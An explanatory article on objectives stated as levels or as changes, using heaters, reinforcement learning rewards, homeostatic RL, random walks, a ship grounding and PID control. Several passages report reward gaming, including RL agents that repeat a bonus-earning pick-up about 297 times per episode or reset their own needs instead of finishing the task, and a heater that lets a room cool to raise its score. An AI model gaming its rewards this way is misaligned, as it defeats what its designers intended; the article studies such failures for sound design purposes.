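# Objectives stated as changes or as levels, and their effect on stability

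## What is the difference between aiming at a level and aiming at a change?

An objective can specify a level to reach or hold, or a change to bring about. A central bank may aim at a certain price level or at a certain rate of inflation. A school may aim at a 90% pass rate or at a pass rate five points higher than last year's. The designers of an AI system may score it on how well it does or on how much it improves. Whether the two kinds of objective are interchangeable, as they often sound, depends largely on what happens after something goes wrong, as the example of a heater shows.

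One heater is set to hold a room at 20 degrees Celsius, and another, in an identical room, is set to keep the temperature from changing. Both rooms start at 20 degrees, and for hours the heaters behave the same way. Then someone opens a window in each room on a cold day. Both heaters go to full power because the fall in temperature violates both objectives, but full power can't stop the fall, and the rooms settle at 14 degrees. When the windows close, the first heater stays at full power until its room is back at 20. The second drops at once to whatever output holds 14 degrees, because warming the room back up would also change the temperature.

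The second heater leaves its room at 14 degrees because its objective penalizes any change in temperature, including a return to 20. Suppose the penalty for the heater that aims for 20 degrees is the square of the room's distance from 20 at each reading. At 14 degrees, that is 36 points per reading until the room warms up. Suppose the second heater's penalty is the square of the difference between one reading and the next. Staying at 14 degrees adds no penalty, while returning to 20 adds 6 points if done in six one-degree steps and 36 if done in a single jump.

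The heater with the 20-degree setting has a *level objective*, which scores the state itself. The other heater has a *change objective*, which scores the difference between the state and a *baseline* (an earlier state or some other state). The change heater lacks a *restoring force*, the part of an objective that pushes the level back after something has displaced it. Control engineers know the same limitation from the standard industrial controller, which can respond both to the present error (the gap between the target and the measured value) and to how fast that error is changing. The rate response reduces overshoot, but on its own it can only stop the error from changing, however large the error is.

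A *growth-rate objective* is a change objective that states the change as a proportion of the baseline. Suppose a shop with sales of 100 aims to grow by 2% a year. On plan, it sells 102 in the first year and 104.04 in the second. If sales stay at 100 in the first year, the target for the second year becomes 102, and the shop stays about 2% below its original path permanently, even if it meets every later target. If the owner had instead set the path itself as the objective (102, then 104.04, and so on), the shop would need to grow by 4.04% in the second year to catch up. That path is a level objective, even though its numbers rise every year, because they are fixed in advance.

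### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on the two kinds of objective comes from *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score. Everything the agent interacts with is its *environment*. Control engineers call the agent a *controller* and the environment a *plant*, and instead of a score they usually use a *cost*, which the controller tries to keep low.

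The *state* is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next. For a heater, it might be the room temperature, the outside temperature and whether the window is open. An *action* is something the agent can do in one step, such as setting its power for the next minute.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Full power below 20 degrees, off above" is a policy. Many policies give each possible action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the policy is the model itself.

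The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. Training tries to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time. A designer defines the reward as a level or a change, but the agent's behaviour depends on the return. If an agent's reward each minute is the room's temperature, its return is larger the longer the room stays warm. If the reward is instead each minute's rise in temperature, the agent gets no reward while the temperature stays the same, however warm the room is.

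Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the total finite when the task has no end, and it favours agents that reach their goals sooner. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. γ can also be read as an estimate of survival, with a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step.

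### Maximising and tracking

Both heaters above *track* a value. One tracks a temperature of 20 and the other a change of zero, and for both, too much is as wrong as too little. Other objectives *maximise*, which means more is always better. The difference between aiming at a level and aiming at a change is not the same for tracking as for maximising, and much confusion comes from applying the answer for one to the other.

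Suppose one heater is instructed to make a room as warm as possible by midnight, and another to raise the temperature as much as possible by midnight. If both rooms are at 14 degrees now, the two instructions rank all outcomes the same way. A final temperature of 26 beats 24, just as a gain of 12 beats a gain of 10. Rewarding the gain minute by minute can leave this ranking unchanged, because successive gains add up to the final temperature minus the starting one (the middle terms cancel, which is called telescoping), though the cancelling has conditions. In tracking, where the goal is to hold the temperature steady, "stay at 20" and "do not change" differ as soon as a disturbance moves the temperature away from 20.

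*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) acknowledges that a minus sign turns any penalty to be minimised into a score to be maximised, but argues that maximising and tracking still differ. Minimising a quantity that cannot fall below zero suggests a known outcome that one wants to reach, whereas maximising suggests open-ended pursuit with no stated limit. The paper traces the contrast to Harry Klopf, who argued in 1982 that theories of homeostasis, in which an organism minimises its deviation from a desired operating point, were too limiting to explain intelligence. Klopf instead proposed heterostasis, the maximisation of something open-ended. Whether or not he was right about intelligence, the contrast gives a usable way to classify an objective by whether there is a value at which the agent should stop pushing the quantity further.

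By this test, some rewards that look like change objectives contain a level. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a theory of motivation in which an organism has a set point for each internal variable, such as temperature or the level of a nutrient. Its *drive* is the distance between its internal state and the set point, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one moment to the next, d(Hₜ) − d(Hₜ₊₁), where H is the internal state and d the distance. The same meal is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfed one. A heater with this kind of reward and a set point of 20 degrees would earn 3 points for warming a room from 14 degrees to 17 and lose 2 for warming it from 20 to 22. Each reward is a difference, but if an open window cools the room, the heater still earns reward for returning it to 20, because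 the distance is measured from 20. The wording alone therefore does not settle which kind of objective one has; one also has to check what quantity the difference is taken in and whether that quantity is measured from a fixed level.

### What the change is measured from

Every change objective needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the same state counts as better or worse. Suppose a heated room was at 20 degrees this morning, lost heat through a window, and is now at 14 degrees and rising. The table lists five baselines that someone might reasonably use.

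| Baseline | Its value | Change at 14 degrees | What can move the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| This morning's temperature | 20 | −6 | Nothing, once the day has begun |
| The reading one minute ago | 13 | +1 | Everything that affects the room, the heater included |
| The room now, had the heater been off all day | 8 | +6 | Weather and windows |
| The room now, had the heater been off for the last minute | 12.5 | +1.5 | Weather, windows and the heater's earlier work |
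| The room next door | 17 | −3 | The neighbour |

This morning's temperature is a *fixed baseline*, set once and kept. The temperature was 20 degrees this morning, so a heater that aims for zero change from that reading behaves exactly like the heater set to 20 degrees. A change objective therefore has a restoring force when the change is measured from a fixed baseline. The other heater settled at 14 degrees because it had a *moving baseline*, which resets as the temperature changes.

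The two rows about a heater that was off come from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes while doing its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty β·d(s; s′) from the task reward, where d measures how far the present state s has departed from a baseline state s′, and β sets the penalty's weight. The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start (the *inaction baseline*), or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action (the *stepwise inaction baseline*). *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) writes the inaction baseline as T(sₜ | s₀, π_inaction), the distribution of states at time t for an agent that starts from s₀ and follows a do-nothing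 policy. The stepwise version replaces s₀ with the previous state sₜ₋₁.

The stepwise inaction baseline differs from a plain comparison with the previous step whenever the world changes by itself. In the table, the room would have cooled from 13 to 12.5 degrees without heating, so the heater's last minute made a difference of 1.5 degrees although the thermometer rose by only 1. A comparison with the previous reading counts the draught's cooling as part of the agent's effect. The inaction baselines try to exclude the draught, but they use hypothetical temperatures, here 12.5 and 8 degrees, which can't be measured. Someone has to estimate them, and has to decide first what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues use an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, but it could also mean that nobody ever switched the agent on.

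*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) sorts the possibilities slightly differently. Its default worlds are the one the agent started in, the one in which it never acted, and the one in which it does nothing from now on. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning about the past. Comparing with a world where it stops now requires two forecasts, one in which the agent takes the action it is considering and one in which it does not.

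An objective can also compare a result with another party's result, as when a firm measures itself against a competitor. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity of this type called *regret*, which Murphy's survey describes as the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy. An agent can look better by this measure without improving if the other party gets worse.

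### Three senses of stability

People who call an objective stable or unstable may mean quite different things. Often they mean that *the level stays within bounds*. Control theory separates systems that return after a push from systems that run away, and calls the case in between *marginal stability*, where the system stays roughly where the push left it. The change heater is marginally stable. A single open window leaves its room six degrees too cold, but no colder. However, its objective doesn't limit the total effect of windows being opened repeatedly over a winter, and even small errors in both directions can move the level a long way in a random walk.

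For someone who trains AI systems, stability more often describes the learning process and means that training does not collapse or loop. A policy can degenerate until it picks the same action in every state, or it can stay close to random no matter how long training continues. It can also settle into a cycle that earns reward on every round. If a designer awards a point for each degree of warming and forgets to subtract points for cooling, a heater can keep earning points by letting the room cool and warming it again.

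An objective stated as a change can also create an incentive to move the baseline. Suppose a heater's score is the evening temperature minus the morning temperature, so a colder morning raises the score. If the heater also runs at night, a policy that lets the room go cold before dawn scores higher than one that keeps it at 20 degrees around the clock, even though the people in the room are worse off.

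A change objective can pass one of these tests and fail another. The change heater has no reason to shift its own baseline, since any shift loses it points when it happens, and holding a temperature steady is not hard to learn, but it fails the test on bounds. The heater with the morning-to-evening score has a fixed baseline all day and will work to undo the damage from an open window, but it has an incentive to start low. A limit on the total reward doesn't guarantee that training will go well either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studies an agent whose reward for relieving its needs can never add up to more than the need it began with, and asks whether it may still fail to learn its task, repeat a rewarded action over and over, or tamper with the needs themselves. Level objectives can have these problems too. For example, "as warm as possible" scores a level but sets no upper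 bound on the temperature.

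## When do the two kinds of objective come to the same thing?

Rewarding every rise in a room's temperature, and charging for every fall, comes to the same thing as rewarding the temperature at the end. Write x₀ for the starting level and xₙ for the level after n steps. The changes add up to

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

because each level in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't alter x₀, so the behaviour with the largest total change is also the one with the highest final level.

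Suppose two heaters each have five hours to warm a room that starts at 14 degrees.

| | Start | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heater, temperature | 14 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| Early heater, change | | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Late heater, temperature | 14 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Late heater, change | | −1 | −1 | +3 | +4 | +4 |

The early heater's changes sum to 8, which is 22 − 14, and the late heater's sum to 9, which is 23 − 14. The late heater therefore scores higher on both total change and final temperature. These two objectives are equivalent because both rooms start at 14 degrees, and neither depends on the temperatures along the way. Anyone sitting in the rooms would prefer the early heater, since its hourly readings average 19.2 degrees, compared with 16.4 for the late one.

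### Growth rates

Unlike absolute changes, percentage changes can add up to more than zero even when the level ends where it started. If a shop's sales rise by 25% and then fall by 20%, they are back where they started, but the two growth rates add up to +5 percentage points. A manager paid on the sum of yearly growth rates could be paid for those five points every two years without any lasting increase in sales.

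Logarithms remove the problem. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* proposes a "log-percent" scale, 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of two values. On that scale the shop's rise is 22.3 and its fall −22.3. As long as the level stays above zero, log growth telescopes as plain changes do:

ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₁) + … + ln(xₙ/xₙ₋₁) = ln(xₙ/x₀)

A higher final level always has a higher logarithm, so maximising total log growth also maximises the final level. For small changes, percentage growth and log growth are nearly equal. For example, growth of 2% is log growth of about 0.0198.

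The two kinds of objective can lead to different choices when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the shop can either raise sales from 100 to 110 for certain or toss a coin that takes them to 200 or 50. The coin toss has the higher average result, 125, but its average log growth is zero, because a doubling and a halving cancel. An owner who maximises average log growth takes the certain 110, and one who maximises average sales tosses the coin. Under uncertainty, maximising average log growth is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the final level.

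### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the middle terms no longer cancel completely. A degree gained now adds 1 point, and losing it k steps later subtracts only γᵏ. The agent keeps the difference, 1 − γᵏ, which is larger the longer it holds the degree. The discounted total therefore depends on the levels along the way.

To see how much they count, take a task that never ends and a level that stays within bounds, and let S be the discounted sum of levels, x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …. The discounted sum of changes is

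(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …) − (x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …)

The second bracket is S. The first is S without its opening term and with one γ fewer in every other term, which makes it (S − x₀)/γ. Subtracting gives

(S − x₀)/γ − S = S(1 − γ)/γ − x₀/γ

Since x₀ is the same for every behaviour and (1 − γ)/γ is positive, ranking behaviours by their discounted changes gives the same order as ranking them by their discounted levels.

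A small alteration to the reward destroys that ranking. Multiply the next level by γ before subtracting, so that each reward is γxₜ₊₁ − xₜ. The first bracket becomes γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …, which is S − x₀, and the total is

(S − x₀) − S = −x₀

Every behaviour now gets the same score. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by the same re-indexing, and shows that if the starting state is random, the total is the average of −x₀, which is still the same for every policy. Designers can therefore add such a term to another reward as a hint without changing which policy is best.

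A short series confirms both results. Let γ be 0.5 and measure temperature in degrees above the outdoor air, so a room returns to 0 after its heater shuts off permanently.

| Levels | Discounted levels (S) | Discounted changes | Discounted changes with γ on the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 0, 0, … | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2, 8, 4, 0, 0, … | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 |

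The room that warms up sooner scores one point higher on both levels and changes, but the two rooms have the same total in the last column. That total depends on the level being bounded. If the level doubled at every step (1, 2, 4, 8, …), each reward in the last column would be 0.5 × 2xₜ − xₜ = 0, and the total would be 0 instead of −1.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the γ-weighted reward to a force such as gravity, where the energy needed to lift a load depends on the heights at the start and finish, not on the route. They also prove the converse, that if the discounted total of a bounded reward over an endless task depends only on where the agent starts, the reward must be the γ-weighted difference of some bounded quantity.

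Discounted changes and discounted levels give the same ranking but on different scales, and the difference matters when the reward has a second part. At γ = 0.99, keeping a room one degree warmer from the next step onwards adds 99 points to the discounted levels and 1 point to the discounted changes. Suppose the reward also subtracts 50 points for the extra fuel. A heater rewarded for levels should then burn the fuel, but one rewarded for changes should not, unless the designer also divides the fuel penalty by 99.

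### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

The best-known use of the result for discounted changes is the theory of motivation described earlier, in which an organism's reward is the reduction in its drive (its distance from a set point). With this reward, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined two traditions, one that explains behaviour as keeping bodily variables stable and one that explains it as learning to maximise reward. Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, they show that

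total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is given, so the policy that collects the most reward also has the smallest discounted deviation from the set point.

One of the theory's predictions shows what discounting does. Suppose an animal is 5 units from its set point and can either move to 2 and back to 5, or to 8 and back to 5. At γ = 0.9 the first trip earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 and the second earns −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, so the animal should take relief first. Without discounting both trips earn zero, and a policy that lets body temperature run to a dangerous extreme and back scores as well as one that keeps it steady. (Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a hill walk and say that the summed height of the path depends only on its two ends. That is true of the summed climbs and descents, not of the summed height.)

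The proof needs several assumptions besides discounting. It compares only paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero and so leaves no remainder. It assumes that the set point never moves, that the animal knows its internal state exactly, and that whatever the animal consumes simply adds to that state. The animal must also estimate from taste and smell how much a food will help, and its estimates must be right on average.

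Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by dropping the last assumption. They add a constant T to the reward for each portion of very palatable food. The constant doesn't cancel, so ten portions add 10T wherever the animal ends up. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount one portion adds to the body's stores. In their simulations, agents that started 50 units below the set point settled at it on ordinary food and above it on very palatable food.

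*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) criticises a different simplification. In the 2014 theory, the body's state does not change when the animal does nothing, so the animal needs to reach its set point only once. Real bodies use up what they take in. The telescoping sum still works in this case, but only if the reward subtracts for hunger as it builds up, just as a heater must be penalised when the temperature falls.

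When Keramati and Gutkin submitted the paper to the journal *eLife*, one reviewer objected that defining drive as distance from the set point already assumes the conclusion. They responded by adding "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract. The reviewer was right about the proof's limits, since it is algebra and only experiments can show whether brains actually compute reward this way. Another objection was that the argument for discounting depends on an animal warming to 45 °C and then returning to normal, which no animal does. This narrows the argument without refuting it. If the animal can't return to normal, the undiscounted total D₀ − Dₙ already includes the full penalty for the deviation, so discounting is needed only to deter deviations that the animal can reverse.

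In reply, Keramati and Gutkin added simulations of agents that started with no prior knowledge, 30 units from the set point, and moved one unit per trial. Among 100,000 agents over 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61, and the average state converged to the set point. They report that agents also stayed within limits without discounting. The theorem can't explain that result, which must come from how the agents learned.

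Rewards that rank policies identically can also differ in how well agents learn from them. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work in agents learning continuous motor control, and the reward defined as the difference in drive performed best. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, researchers have since used the approach with camera-like inputs and on real robots.

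Metoyer found a case where agents failed to learn a task even though the reward favored completing it. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they could earn up to 0.75 in extra reward for relieving three artificial needs. When they also had an action that reset the needs directly, they solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet in every layout Metoyer checked, some route that reached the goal scored at least 1.46, about twice what the failing agents earned. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 points per reset, in the one setting where this was tried, agents solved the task in all 20 runs.

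### What breaks the equivalence

The changes add up to the final level minus the starting level only if every change is counted and rises and falls count equally. Consider a heater that is scored on how much the room warms after a morning reading. If it lets the room cool overnight from 18 degrees to 10 and then warms it to 19, it scores 19 − 10 = 9, because the fall happened before the reading. Keeping the room at 18 until the reading and then warming it to 20 scores only 20 − 18 = 2, even though the room ends up warmer. If the overnight fall were counted too, the first score would be −8 + 9 = 1, and the warmer room would score higher.

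If gains and losses are weighted unequally, leaving a state and returning to it changes the total score. If each lost degree subtracts half a point and each gained degree adds one, cooling a room by 2 degrees and rewarming it scores −1 + 2 = 1 point each time. Metoyer tested the extreme case, a fixed bonus for events such as picking up an object, with repeats rewarded and no penalty for undoing them. All 20 agents exploited it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode and a total bonus of 77. If losses instead count double, turning a heater off for a repair that loses 3 degrees but then allows a gain of 4 scores −6 + 4 = −2. Skipping the repair scores higher, even though it leaves the room one degree colder.

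Discounted changes and discounted levels can rank outcomes differently when a task ends early. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two rooms start at 10 degrees. The first goes to 14 and back to 10, while the second stays at 10 and then reaches 13. If scoring stops there, the second room scores higher on changes (0 + 2.7 = 2.7 against 4 − 3.6 = 0.4), but the first scores higher on the levels after the start (14 + 9 = 23 against 10 + 11.7 = 21.7). Metoyer's version of the identity, which holds for episodes of any length, shows why. In the sum of discounted changes, the last level has a weight of γⁿ⁻¹, here 0.9, and the level before it has a weight of only (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻², here 0.1. The γ-weighted reward is no longer neutral either, because its total over n steps is γⁿxₙ − x₀, which depends on where the agent finishes, as Jenner and colleagues show.

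Squaring the misses from a target is a bigger problem, because it reverses the ranking even with no discounting and a fixed start. Suppose a room at 20 degrees should warm by 2 degrees an hour, to 22 and then 24, but the heater fails for the first hour. In the second hour it can carry on at the target rate and warm the room by 2 degrees, or catch up by warming it by 4. Scored on changes, the penalty is (0 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² = 4 for carrying on and (0 − 2)² + (4 − 2)² = 8 for catching up. Scored on levels, it is (20 − 22)² + (22 − 24)² = 8 for carrying on and (20 − 22)² + (24 − 24)² = 4 for catching up. If the misses in the changes were added without squaring, the shortfall of 2 and the later excess of 2 would cancel. Squaring turns each into a penalty of 4, so under the change objective catching up adds as much penalty as the original failure.

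Squaring before taking the difference avoids this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that Keramati and Gutkin's reward is one case of a general method for converting an objective on an accumulated quantity into per-step rewards. A heater rewarded for each reduction in the room's squared distance from 20 degrees gets 36 points in total for warming the room from 14 to 20, whether it takes one step or six, and loses those 36 points if the room cools back to 14.

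## Why can the level wander when only its change is controlled?

Over a winter, some disturbances cool the change heater's room and others warm it. They cancel out on average, but the room's typical distance from 20 degrees keeps growing for as long as they continue.

Let x be the gap between the level and where it should be, and let e be a *shock*, an unpredictable push that arrives in each step. Suppose the shocks average zero, are independent (none gives any hint of the next) and have a *standard deviation*, or typical size, of 1. A controller that holds only the change to its target does nothing about the existing gap, so each shock joins it:

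xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Starting from zero, the gap after n steps is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The square of a standard deviation is the *variance*, and the variances of independent quantities add. The gap therefore has variance n and standard deviation √n, which is 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400. Statisticians call this a *random walk*. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the gap after 100 steps is more than 10 units in either direction in about one run in three. The changes are still controlled equally well throughout, because each misses its target by a single shock, and no controller that acts before the shock arrives can do better. For the same reason, a central bank that aims only at inflation lets the price level wander, and a run of software updates can end far from the first version.

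Now let the controller close half of the existing gap in each step, so that xₜ = ½xₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The variance V settles where one more step leaves it the same:

V = V/4 + 1, so V = 4/3

The level's standard deviation is then about 1.15, whether after 100 steps or 10,000. But the correction makes the changes more variable. Each change now combines a shock and a correction, eₜ − ½xₜ₋₁, and has variance 1 + V/4 = 4/3, where V is the level's variance. The standard deviation of the changes therefore rises from 1 to about 1.15.

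If the controller closes a fraction k of the gap, the same reasoning gives a variance of 1/(k(2 − k)) for the level and 2/(2 − k) for the changes.

| Fraction of the gap closed per step | Standard deviation of the level | Standard deviation of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 after 100 steps, and rising | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 2 |

Closing a tenth of the gap keeps the level within bounds and makes the changes less than 3% more variable. Closing the whole gap instead of half improves the level slightly but makes the changes much more variable. Correcting by more than the whole gap makes both worse.

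All of this assumes that a shock stays in the level until something removes it. If each shock disappears on its own, correcting it does harm, as a classroom demonstration by the quality-management teacher W. Edwards Deming shows. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a mark on a table, and each marble lands a little off. Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* lists four rules for aiming the funnel. Under one rule, the funnel stays over the mark, and the misses have a standard deviation of, say, 1. Under another, the person moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last miss. The standard deviation then rises to 1.41, because each miss combines that marble's own error with the reverse of the previous marble's error.

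Setting the funnel over the spot where the last marble fell produces the random walk again, because the aim is now a moving baseline. The remaining rule places the funnel as far on the other side of the mark as the last marble missed. The marbles then swing from side to side, but if the errors are independent, their typical miss after n drops grows only as √n, as in the random walk. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* calls this an explosion, which is too strong in that case. Olsen's *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* concludes more generally that adjusting a system in response to random variation can make it perform much worse. So one needs to know whether a miss persists before adding a restoring force.

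### Bias and dead reckoning

A constant error in measuring the change accumulates, whereas random shocks at least partly cancel. Suppose an instrument overstates every change by b. A controller that holds the reading on target then delivers b too little in each step, so after t steps the level is b × t too low. With b = 0.1, the shortfall after 100 steps is 10, the same as the typical effect of the random shocks. After 10,000 steps the shortfall is 1,000, while the typical effect of the shocks is only about 100. If the controller also reads the level and closes half the gap in each step, the same bias lowers the level by at most 0.2.

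A change calculated from two readings of a level gauge avoids this problem. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high does so both times, so the difference is correct. The problem arises when changes are measured directly and added up, as sailors did for centuries. In *dead reckoning*, a navigator starts from a known position and adds the distance covered since, estimated from speed, heading and time.

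In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* unintentionally controlled only its changes in position. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) explains that the cable of the satellite-navigation antenna came loose 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which did not account for wind, current or sea, and the autopilot could not detect the switch. About 33 and a half hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The position error had grown at an average of half a knot, while the ship was making about 14 knots.

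The autopilot had a level objective, which was to keep the ship on a planned track. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) records that when the captain checked the bridge on the last evening, the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of the track. But the autopilot was steering by an estimated position that was a sum of changes, so it kept the estimate on the track rather than the ship. The ship also carried an independent radio-navigation receiver. The NTSB concluded that an autopilot that compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they disagreed might have prevented the accident.

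### Errors that accumulate and errors that grow

In the random walk each shock enters the level once and keeps its original size. A different rule for setting targets makes one shock count many times. Suppose a manager asks each year for the same increase as the business achieved last year. A lucky year raises the next target, and a business that meets the new target, apart from that year's shock, carries the luck forward. The change itself is now a random walk, and the level is the sum of its values. After 100 steps the first shock has entered the level 100 times, the second 99 times and the last once. The variance is

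100² + 99² + … + 1² = (100 × 101 × 201)/6 = 338,350

and the standard deviation about 580, compared with 10 when the target for the change stays fixed.

Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives the same formula for a device that tracks its position by measuring its own acceleration. The device adds up accelerations to get speed and adds up speeds to get position, so the noise is summed twice and the typical position error grows with time t as t^1.5. A constant bias ε in the acceleration causes a position error that grows faster, as εt²/2.

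Woodman also measured the drift. He left a small motion sensor lying still, recorded it for 60 seconds at a time and computed where each of 500 recordings placed it at the end. The average answer was 152.67 metres from where it lay. Nearly all of the error was horizontal, with only 1.76 metres in height. The cause was the gyroscopes, which measure how fast the device is turning. Their summed errors gave a slightly wrong tilt, and part of the pull of gravity then passed for sideways acceleration. A tilt error of 0.05 degrees is enough to put the position out by about 3.9 metres in half a minute. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres, which omits the half in his own formula.)

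When the manufacturer's software combined the gyroscope readings with those of a magnetic sensor that can find north, the average error fell to 5.21 metres. Most of the drift disappeared because the software could now correct the orientation against a fixed reference. The position still had no such reference. Woodman points out that a magnetic reference only slows the growth of the position error, while a satellite fix can correct the position itself.

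An error in the level grows exponentially when the rule scales up the last change. If the manager asks each year for 1.1 times last year's increase, a shock of 1 to the first year's increase adds 1 to the level that year, 1.1 the next year, 1.21 the year after, and so on. This is *amplification*, in which an old error grows even without new ones, whereas in the other cases errors only *accumulate*.

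| Rule for the next change | Effect on the level, after 100 steps, of a shock of 1 in the first | Standard deviation of the level after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Close half the gap | Almost 0 | 1.15 |
| Aim for a fixed change | 1 | 10 |
| Repeat the last achieved change | 100 | About 580 |
| Aim for 1.1 times the last achieved change | About 138,000 | About 331,000 |

Suppose the shocks stop after step 100. Under the fixed target, the gap stays constant and one correction removes it permanently. If the manager repeats the last change, the level keeps moving at a steady pace, so the manager has to reset the target for the change as well as correct the level. With the factor of 1.1, the movement speeds up, and any error left after a reset grows again. With a factor below 1, the level again follows a random walk, but a wider one. At 0.5, for example, each shock eventually moves the level by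 twice the shock's size.

### How control engineers correct a level

Engineers have three standard ways of responding to an error. *Proportional control* responds to the error's present size, for example by closing half the gap. *Integral control* responds to the sum of all errors so far, and *derivative control* responds to how fast the error is changing. A controller that combines all three is called a PID controller.

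American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) explains proportional and integral control with a car's cruise control. Proportional control alone leaves the car slightly off its set speed, because the correction shrinks with the error. The leftover gap of 0.2 in the biased example has the same cause. Integral control removes the offset, because even a tiny error keeps adding to the sum until the throttle responds. But it can also overshoot, so a car that could not hold 60 going uphill may do 80 on the way down.

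The distance travelled explains that overshoot. The sum of the car's speed errors is the distance by which it has fallen behind schedule. Speed is the change in distance, so by the telescoping sum from the previous section, integral control of the change is proportional control of the level. Adding integral control to a change objective supplies the restoring force it lacked, but also makes the car make up the lost distance.

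Integral control can overshoot after the equipment has been stuck at its limit. Suppose a heater with integral control aims for 20 degrees, but an open window keeps the room at 14 for two hours. The accumulated error grows by 12 degree-hours, although the heater is already at full power. After the window closes, the room has to spend 12 degree-hours above 20 to cancel that error, such as four hours at 23 degrees. FBSwiki's *PID Control*, a companion page to a control textbook, calls this *windup* and describes the usual remedy, which feeds the difference between the commanded and the actual output back into the controller.

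Delay causes overshoot even without integral control. Suppose shower water suddenly turns 8 degrees too cold, and each turn of the valve responds to the temperature one step earlier. The gap from the right temperature then follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kxₜ₋₁, where k is again the fraction of the gap that the bather tries to correct.

| Fraction corrected | Gap in degrees, step by step |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −8, −8, −6, −4, −2.5, −1.5, −0.9 |
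| 0.5 | −8, −8, −4, 0, 2, 2, 1 |
| 1 | −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0, −8 |
| 1.5 | −8, −8, 4, 16, 10, −14, −29 |

With no delay, correcting the whole gap would bring the water to the right temperature in one step. With one step of delay, the same correction makes the water swing endlessly between too hot and too cold, and a stronger correction makes the swings grow. So a level objective can also amplify errors. When each correction covers only half the gap and random shocks of standard deviation 1 arrive in every step, the delay still raises the level's standard deviation from 1.15 to 1.55.

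A. W. Phillips, an electrical engineer who became an economist, brought this problem to economic policy in *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy* (1954). He argued that economists judged policies by where the economy would finally settle and ignored the path to that point. A policy with a satisfactory end point could cause fluctuations on the way, or make a stable economy unstable. An economist who reached similar conclusions in 1960 without knowing of Phillips's paper adds, in *Phillips and stabilisation policy as a threat to stability* (2010), that adjusting such a policy in the direction common sense suggests may make matters worse.

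In *A Simple Model of Irving Fisher's Price-Level Stabilization Rule*, Humphrey applied Phillips's method to a price level that starts at twice its target. The loss is the squared gap, added up over time. Keeping the money supply fixed gives a loss of 1/100, and proportional control gives a slightly lower loss of 1/102. Derivative control gives 1/50, twice the loss with a fixed money supply. In this model prices return to target unaided, and a rule that opposes any change in prices slows the return, much as the change heater would slow the rewarming of its room.

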